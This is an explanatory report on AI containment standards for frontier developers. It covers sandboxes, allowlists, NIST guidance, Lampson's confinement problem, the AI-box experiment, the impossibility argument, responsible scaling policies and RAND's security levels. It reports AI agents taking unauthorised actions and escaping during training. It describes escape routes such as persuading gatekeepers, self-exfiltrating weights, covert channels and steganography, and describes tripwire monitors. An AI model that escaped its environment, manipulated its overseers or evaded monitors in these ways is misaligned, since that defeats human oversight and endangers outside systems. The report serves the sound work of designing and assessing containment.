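# Containment standards for frontier AI development: what they would require and why few exist

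## What containment means and what counts as a standard

In AI development, containment means the measures that stop an AI system from reaching computer systems, networks or people outside the environment its developer intended for it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Their newest models work as agents: the developer connects a model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agents can plan and act on their own in ways that affect real-world systems, sometimes with hardly any human oversight, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put it in a request for comments that Collins (2026), in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards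 for Agentic AI*, described. Between July and October 2026 four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents during training or testing, by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

A containment standard would be a shared, written requirement that sets out when a developer needs containment, what the containment must achieve and how somebody checks it. Following a model through the months before its release helps show what the standard would have to cover.

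### A model's life before release

A model starts with pre-training. The developer feeds it a massive body of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, until it predicts that data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). This difference in cost makes the weights well worth stealing. At this stage the model can affect almost nothing outside itself, because it has no tools and only produces predictions from the data it is given.

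That changes with reinforcement learning, or RL training, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to its score. Many tasks require tools, and the developer decides what those tools can reach. OpenAI gives its agents browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Until July 2026, some of OpenAI's research runs could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. The company paused such runs after one of that summer's incidents, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Since October, its agents have trained in what Engadget calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web pages.

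The basic tool for containing a model is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the developer builds to hold the model's code and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes nested barriers. The sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) separates the work from the physical machine, and a perimeter cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

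TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, so sealing everything is not practical. For those connections, a developer can use an allowlist, which names the outside services a sandbox may contact and blocks everything else. The developer can also route the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, a controlled exit where staff or software can inspect and record what passes. This gives the developer a chance to notice unusual traffic to a permitted service.

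Next comes evaluation, although in practice developers also test models while training is still under way. The developer, or an outside tester, measures what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers. The model may have the same tools as in RL training, and often fewer restraints, because a model that refuses harmful requests will hide part of its ability from the tester. NIST's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied it with models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI and does not imply ability beyond humans.)

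The developer then deploys the model internally, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, often well before the public sees it. An internal model can have far more access than a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper list read access to the company's private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. Some companies also use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's summary of the company's November 2026 post. Internal use can also be extensive. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026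 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* noted.

Containment therefore loosens as a model moves from training to internal use. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. Once employees use the model for practical work, the company relies more on alignment (training a model to act as its developer intends) and on system-level controls. A fully isolated coding assistant would be of little use to them. But wide access also makes the boundary that containment is supposed to protect harder to define. Kwon and Casper argue that when a system can call on other AI systems and modify the code they depend on, it is hard even to say where "the system" ends. A developer has to write down the intended environment before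 anyone can tell whether an agent has left it.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

AI companies use "security" and "safeguards" to mean at least three things: preventing theft, keeping the model from escaping, and stopping customers from misusing a released model.

Weight security consists of measures that prevent anyone from copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems. RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate access to a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND extended its work to the know-how behind the models, some of which a person could give away in a brief conversation. The concern is still that secrets will reach the wrong people.

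Containment proper means keeping the model in, where the danger comes from the model itself. US agencies now use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm with hidden instructions, the agencies do not count that as a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent.

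To guard against misuse by customers, developers restrict what users may do, filter inputs and outputs, and train models to refuse harmful requests. In designing these defences, developers assume that the harmful idea comes from the user.

A good defence against thieves can be useless for containing an agent, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them at one gigabyte a day. A thief would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to send the weights out over that line. RAND said in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Now suppose an agent on the same machines sends a two-kilobyte command to another company's server. The cap would allow half a million such commands a day, and a single one could do damage.

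Conversely, a strict allowlist would block the agent's command if the other company's server were not on the list, but it would not stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the weights on a disk. A filter built for customers is of little use during an evaluation if the developer has switched it off for the test. Even if the filter is left on, it may not block anything, since the user's request can be harmless even when the way the agent carries it out is not.

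The aims overlap at one point. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside machine would defeat both weight security and containment, and the US agencies single out this channel, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Still, a company that is well defended against foreign spies can be poorly prepared for its own agents, and a document that sets a demanding level for weight security or containment provides little information about the other.

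### Policies, guidance, standards, certificates and laws

People use "standard" loosely in this field, for documents with very different force.

A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. Frontier developers usually publish theirs as a safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody in that chain is independent of OpenAI. Some company documents are written to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Other documents are closer to statements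 of intent. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed practices for RL training and called safety cases (structured arguments, used in aviation and nuclear power, that a system is safe enough to operate) an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Government guidance is official advice that nobody has to follow. The main example for containment is the set of ten key practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations on adopting agents in critical infrastructure and defence. That advice is for users of agents and would be much less useful to a developer during a training run.

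A technical standard is more exact than guidance. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), brings experts together to agree on requirements. Ideally, these are precise enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict on the same company. Guidance can be a step towards a standard. NIST, for instance, passes lessons from its project on identity and authorisation for AI agents to standards bodies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

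A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular organisation or product met a standard at the time of the assessment. Companies already obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The weakness for AI is that a certificate covers only that moment. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can retrain and reconnect its internal systems continuously, with no release to mark the change, so a one-off assessment may soon be out of date.

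Finally, a law creates duties that a state can enforce. Governments can also make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that federal contractors must implement NIST's catalogue of security controls under US procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to gain similar force by becoming the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, but it would take a contract or a lawsuit to confirm that forecast.

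### Four tests for a containment standard

Four tests distinguish a working containment standard from a statement of good intentions. They concern what the document can do more than its title.

A containment standard has to state its trigger, the fact about a model or its use that switches the duty on. The Preparedness Framework does this fairly well. It defines a "High" capability threshold that calls for safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one that calls for them during development, whatever the plans for release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are vaguer. They address models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines the word. A federal bill they examined would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. That is too late for containment, because RL training,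 evaluation and internal deployment would all be over or well under way.

The document also needs to state a level of protection, so that a developer knows what its barriers must withstand. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that it now designs its boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". A standard needs this kind of statement, but OpenAI's doesn't specify how capable the attacking agents are or how long the barrier has to last. The state laws set no level of protection. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told Transformer that they oblige companies to publish more about their safety practices without requiring those practices to meet any minimum bar for quality.

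Outsiders must be able to check compliance. Users report problems with a released product and researchers test it, but an internal model gets no such outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. In California, the largest developers send summaries of their internal risks to the state's emergency services office, where a single adviser reviews them, according to Transformer. Illinois will go further from January 2028 by requiring outside audits, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

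A full public description of a sandbox would also help an attacker, so it is debatable how much outsiders need to see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and allows for both public reports and private reports to regulators.

Failure must also have a consequence that the company does not choose for itself, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop a training run. Voluntary guidance carries no such consequence. Developers sometimes restrict themselves. OpenAI paused internal training in 2026 and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Those were real sacrifices, but a competitor in the same position could have carried on, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

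As of December 2026, there are many guidance documents and promises on containment, but very few of them pass all four tests. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving agents and a task group on monitoring and containing them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

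## Early arguments about confining an AI, 1973 to 2021

The problem of confining a program is much older than any AI that would need confining. It began as a question about privacy on shared computers, which Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson wanted a way to constrain any program, however badly it behaves, so that it can pass information only to the customer who called it. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's tax calculator on confidential figures. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but the program has to read the figures, and it might pass them to its owner. If it gets the tax wrong, the customer has the wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

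He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. A program can write to storage that its owner reads later. It can misuse a legitimate channel such as the bill, which the owner has to see and whose amount could encode a few bits of data. Or it can use a covert channel, a side effect not intended to carry information. His example was the load on the machine. A program that varies how hard it works changes the speed of other programs, and one of those can read the changes as a signal.

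Total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would prevent these leaks. Lampson thought it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed letting a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer also decides in advance what the bill will contain and what side effects the program will have, and the operating system enforces those decisions, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can limit the capacity of the covert channels and accept some leakage.

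How much a cap helps depends on what it protects. If the remaining channel carries one bit a second, the two terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about half a million years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The same doubt applies to AI, because a developer can test the barriers it knows about but cannot show that its list is complete. The AI case is worse in two other ways. Lampson's program needed an owner outside to receive the data, whereas an AI agent can do damage on its own, and it can also talk to the people guarding it.

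### Talking the gatekeeper round

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, took up that last point in 2002. People kept suggesting to him that developers could seal an AI in hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, and let it out once they were convinced it was safe. He answered that an AI far more intelligent than a human would persuade them to release it. He offered to play the AI to demonstrate this.

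In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person played an AI and another played its gatekeeper in a private chat that lasted at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse release for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and won only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it out. Neither player would ever reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, with $10 for Russell and $20 for McFadzean if they did not release him. Both let him out, and he later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and then stopped.

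Other people also played the AI box game. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI risk, lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and picked his own opponents. It credits both Corwin and Eliezer Yudkowsky with winning many of their games, but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. In later accounts, the gatekeeper let the AI out in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and held out in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

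This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". His opponents had volunteered, and only a little money depended on their answer. Because of the secrecy rule, nobody can examine which arguments worked or judge whether they would work on a trained guard. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes the fair objection that prison guards rarely let prisoners go voluntarily, even when the prisoners are cleverer.

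But the rules also held the AI player back. If the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint for a dangerous machine, that didn't count as an escape, though a real AI might need nothing more. The AI player was also only human. Still, some people who felt sure they would refuse gave in within an evening. A developer could reasonably conclude that no single person who talks to the system should be able to release it. Yudkowsky's protocol didn't test that arrangement, because it allowed only one gatekeeper. He listed a committee as a variant for others to try.

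### Leakproof worlds and oracles

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed confinement in connection with the idea of an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Chalmers asked whether people could let this happen inside a simulated world without any information leaking out. He wrote, in a line quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". The pointlessness matters more in practice. Researchers can't study or use a system that gives them no information, and reading any result opens a channel, which is much the same reason Lampson's total isolation had failed.

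Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to limit how much an AI could communicate. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) defined the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for confining an AI more securely. It graded communication by how much information passes, introduced "safe questions" and guarded against steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking output. In the strictest setting, the AI answers only yes or no. Ten such answers carry ten bits, whereas a 2,000-character page of plain text takes up 16,000, so the AI has little room for persuasion. Yampolskiy claimed only that confinement might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI, and he advised against ever letting it out.

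In the same year Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all at Oxford, published *Thinking inside the box*, on "oracle AI", a confined system that can only answer questions. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that oracles are strictly safer than AIs free to act, but not particularly safe, since their users could still fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the answers. Between them, the Oxford paper and Yampolskiy's discussed physical isolation, limits on input and output, shaping the AI's motives, and testing it in a virtual world where bad intentions would show first. They also discussed wiping the AI's memory at intervals, which is similar to Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next.

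All these proposals give up usefulness for safety. An oracle can recommend a change to a company's code, but a person has to make it, whereas the agents of 2026 can make it themselves.

### From thought experiment to engineering

James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy brought the subject closer to ordinary computer security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and a more detailed version, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans on most cognitive tasks. The three researchers wanted a container to hold such a system during testing, when developers don't yet know whether the system is safe. They didn't expect the container to hold it permanently.

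Testing has an awkward circularity, because an unsafe AI may have reason to falsify the tests. For this reason Babcock and colleagues thought that unplugging the machine from the internet would not be enough (how far isolation suffices is still in dispute). An air gap does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering. They also found that every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. They divided the work into seven problems, and their answers amount to a list of requirements:

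- **Threat model.** Developers estimate what the AI might want and which security flaws it could find at different levels of ability.
- **Security against usability.** Developers match the strictness of the container to the risk, and know what it will cost them in convenience and speed.
- **Mechanisms.** The container combines existing tools of different types, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole. It also has to work on the clusters and graphics processors that AI research uses, for which nobody had designed these tools.
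- **Sensitive information.** Developers keep details of the container, and personal information about the researchers, away from the AI.
- **Human factors.** The laboratory screens and trains the few people who deal with the AI, and prevents it from sending messages to anyone else.
- **Tripwires.** Monitors shut the AI down when they detect an anomaly, and the AI can neither study nor disable them.
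- **Graceful degradation.** The container holds when one layer fails, and intrusion detection alerts the developers to the attempt.

The guidelines also set three criteria for success. Independent experts must eventually be able to trust the design, it must suit many kinds of AI and laboratory, and researchers must find it usable. Usability matters because a researcher who finds the container too obstructive may break something critical to get around it, and a team tired of false alarms may switch off its tripwires.

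Most earlier proposals were designed for a superintelligence and therefore required the strictest possible confinement. Babcock and colleagues added two less strict levels and predicted who would tolerate each level.

| Level | Examples | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Most teams, if it is simple and convenient, including those that don't expect to reach human-level AI |
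| Medium | Live outside supervision tested by drills; specialised hardware; no memory of the researchers between runs | Responsible teams that know they may have human-level AI, if costs stay within the same order of magnitude |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; computation on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Probably nobody in a race, because the user would fall behind |

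The last column was the authors' judgement and was not based on a survey or experiment. Still, the sandbox, virtual machine and network perimeter that OpenAI described in 2026 belong mostly to the light level on this scale, with monitoring added.

### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued on mathematical grounds that total containment is impossible, because there are limits on what any computer can calculate.

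The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can do this correctly in every case. If such a method existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the code of any program, works out whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop exactly when the method predicts that it won't, so the method cannot exist.

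Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as input D and acts on the world according to its output. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it when R(D) would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy depends on solving the "harming problem", which means computing a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly returns true if R(D) would harm humans and false if it would not.

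"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (2021) argues that no function, which it calls Harm, can correctly decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm humans. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I, and then carries out an action that harms humans. Running T does no harm in itself, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops. Anyone with a perfect Harm function could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible, so there can be no perfect Harm function.

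Finally, the authors extend this from programs in general to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and can take at least one harmful action. Predicting its behaviour would then be as hard as predicting how every program behaves, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is correct, but much narrower than the title. It shows that no single procedure can give the right verdict on every possible program, but does not settle what a developer can establish about a particular program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers have formally verified that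 an operating system does what its design requires.

Alfonseca and colleagues had foreseen this reply. They argued that formal verification works only on restricted classes of programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way. CSER answered that even an AI better than people at everything they routinely do does not need to run arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to. CSER's position seems stronger on what is possible in principle. It is less reassuring in practice, and CSER conceded that complex programs can still have consequences that nobody foresees.

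The definition of "containable" further limits the result. It requires a containment strategy to let harmless behaviour through, so a machine that never acts on the world does not qualify. The proof also assumes that isolation works. According to the paper, T can do no harm while it runs, because a Turing machine (the idealised computer of the theory) is isolated from the external world. The theorem is about deciding what to let out, and it does not show that a given isolated machine will break its barriers.

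A cautious developer can also avoid needing a perfect verdict by approving only the programs it can prove safe within a set time and blocking everything else. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would approve no harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. Writing that definition would be extremely hard, and the theorem assumes it already exists. An allowlist requires even less, since it blocks a connection without predicting what the agent would do with it.

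The paper's 2016 preprint called containment impossible in principle. The published version narrows the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate solutions could leave an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. Sawsan Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* later set a similarly high bar by defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Engineers don't guarantee that for bridges or aircraft, and a containment standard would not have to guarantee it either.

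### Requirements without an owner

By 2021, a developer who wanted to contain an AI had a fair list of measures to take, and no one had proved them futile. But hardly anyone had said which developers should be required to take them. Babcock and colleagues addressed "AGI developers" in general and relied on responsible ones to act voluntarily.

The guidelines also didn't say at what capability the duty to contain an AI should begin, and left it to future work to determine which level of containment a given risk calls for. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) found the language of AGI containment still too undeveloped for practical application. The guidelines asked independent experts to review the design of a container, but gave nobody the job of visiting a laboratory to check that its staff were using the container. Although the guidelines anticipated that competition would make heavy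 containment impractical, they proposed no rule that would bind a careful developer's rivals as well.

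## Voluntary commitments and security levels against theft, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 governments and companies began to assign security duties to named developers, which earlier writers on containment had not done. The main purpose was to stop people from stealing models.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). One was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the companies would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", allow access only to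 staff whose jobs required it, and look for insider threats as carefully as they did when protecting their most valuable trade secrets.

The commitments did touch on models acting by themselves. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, including for whether a model could copy itself. But they made no promise about how they would contain such a model during testing.

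Eight more companies signed up that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies that signed in July had also agreed to set up or join a forum for "shared standards and best practices" (copy of the text in Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). A company could satisfy the security commitment with almost any level of spending, because nobody had specified which attackers the safeguards had to stop.

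In October 2023, OpenAI said it protected its weights by sharing them only with its partner Microsoft and giving everyone else access through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. An API passes requests and answers but not the model itself. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it doesn't limit what the model can reach from inside OpenAI.

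### Anthropic's safety levels

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, had suggested that developers publish "responsible scaling policies", which would make further scaling conditional on safeguards. Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish one. Its policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023).

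Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but can't yet use them reliably. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic only sketched ASL-4, and acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety doesn't hold at that level, because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist and nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model.

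Anthropic used the term "containment risks" for risks from "merely possessing a powerful AI model". Its two examples were a stolen model that helps somebody produce weapons of mass destruction and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Nearly all of the containment measures for ASL-3, however, addressed theft. With these measures in place, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and a state should be able to do so only at significant expense.

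Anthropic justified this by predicting that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. The prediction was reasonable in 2023, but it doesn't cover an agent that does damage without copying its weights elsewhere.

Anthropic did include one real containment duty among its deployment measures. At ASL-3, it would log all internal use, including RL training, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". This would help detect an escape but not prevent one.

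The policy also had a fairly exact trigger. To test whether a model could survive outside the laboratory, Anthropic drafted five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. For all five, the model would have a command line with an internet connection, which would also give it a route out of the laboratory. In one task, the only stated limit on where it could go was an instruction in the prompt.

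To avoid training past a threshold by accident, Anthropic set its warning tests to trigger early. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. With the sixfold safety buffer Anthropic aimed for, the warning should come at 100. The company tested after every fourfold increase, so a test at 99 units might find nothing, but the next would come at 396, still below 600. Anthropic would then pause training until it had the measures for the next level in place.

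The sketch of ASL-4 went further, saying that theft should be prohibitively costly for a state even with help from many employees "and the model itself". Anthropic also expected to need external audits, alarms that trigger a shutdown, and evidence that the model would not undermine the safety measures. It described all of this as an early guess. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first version in October 2024, with the stated aim of making the rules more proportional to the risk.

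### OpenAI's category for a model that gets out

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI graded models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, the category that covered escape. A model would be critical on autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning copy its own weights out of the company. It would also be critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or conduct AI research fully autonomously.

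After applying its safeguards, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and would continue to develop only those that scored high or below. If a model scored high before safeguards, OpenAI would also tighten security against exfiltration. It said this might require restricting access to a short list of people or running the model only in "restricted environments". The second measure could work as containment, but OpenAI said only that it might be needed.

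Because the top grade is defined by "current prevailing security," the same model could be critical in a badly defended laboratory and only high in a well-defended one. A laboratory that grades a model critical on this criterion has also found that its barriers are inadequate. OpenAI sought to address this problem by forecasting the grades so that it would have time to prepare.

The framework also contained a sample scorecard with two relevant tests. In one, the model tries to break through the defences around its own weights. In the other, it tries to persuade employees to copy the weights to a new location, much like Yudkowsky's AI-box game with OpenAI's staff as the gatekeepers. The scorecard's results were invented for illustration, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI ran either test.

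The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but found it very vague in places. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he also thought that the thresholds for a "critical" score, and for a "high" score on autonomy, were set too high, and that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit. His complaint about autonomy is particularly relevant to containment. A model scored "high" only if it could contribute significantly to its own improvement, but an agent can do damage on another company's server with much less ability than that.

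### RAND's five levels

Both companies had promised strong security without saying in much detail what that meant. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, supplied the detail, and Anthropic had already drawn on a draft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and the US national security agencies, and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords to using dishonest suppliers, bribery, burglary and military takeover. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the thief trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing the original files. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods.

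It then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts to rate how likely each class was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The ratings assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary security. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

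The scores helped determine what each security level requires. If a class of attacker scored above 1 for some method, the corresponding level had to include a defence against that method. RAND adjusted the resulting lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
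|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
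| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage for weights, output limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", mainly because AI companies need their models online to serve customers, and no combination of off-the-shelf products can protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers would need hardware that nobody had yet built, including a tamper-resistant device that could run a model while revealing only its answers. They would probably also need help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years. RAND based this judgement on existing engineering and left out any measure that would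 require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the higher levels more than the table suggests. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND cautioned that its lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

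The SL5 Task Force, a specialist group, has since been developing designs that would make SL5, the top level, achievable. Public information about developers' security comes mostly from the developers, whose announcements are weak evidence of what their defences would withstand. For example, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put its ASL-3 protections into effect for Claude Opus 4, which would place its aims somewhere near SL3.

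### What the levels would do against an agent

RAND's security levels would only partly contain a model, which RAND did not design them to do. An agent's weights sit on one set of machines. To use a tool, the model produces a short text command, which other software carries out, often on a separate machine that serves as the sandbox. RAND's strictest measures protect the weights, so a developer could keep the weights in SL4 storage and still give the sandbox an open internet connection.

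Some of RAND's measures would nevertheless restrain an agent if the developer applied them to the sandbox as well:

- **Least privilege (SL1).** Each account gets only the access it needs, so an agent with a narrow task can reach few systems.
- **Decoys (SL3).** A fake server or password that no legitimate user would touch can expose an agent as well as a human intruder.
- **Application allowlisting (SL4).** Only approved programs can run. RAND recommended this especially for sandboxes.
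- **Hardware-protected logs (SL4).** An agent could not erase the record of what it had done.
- **A completely isolated network (SL5).** An agent whose tools were all inside it would have no connection to the outside, but RAND exempted models in production use.

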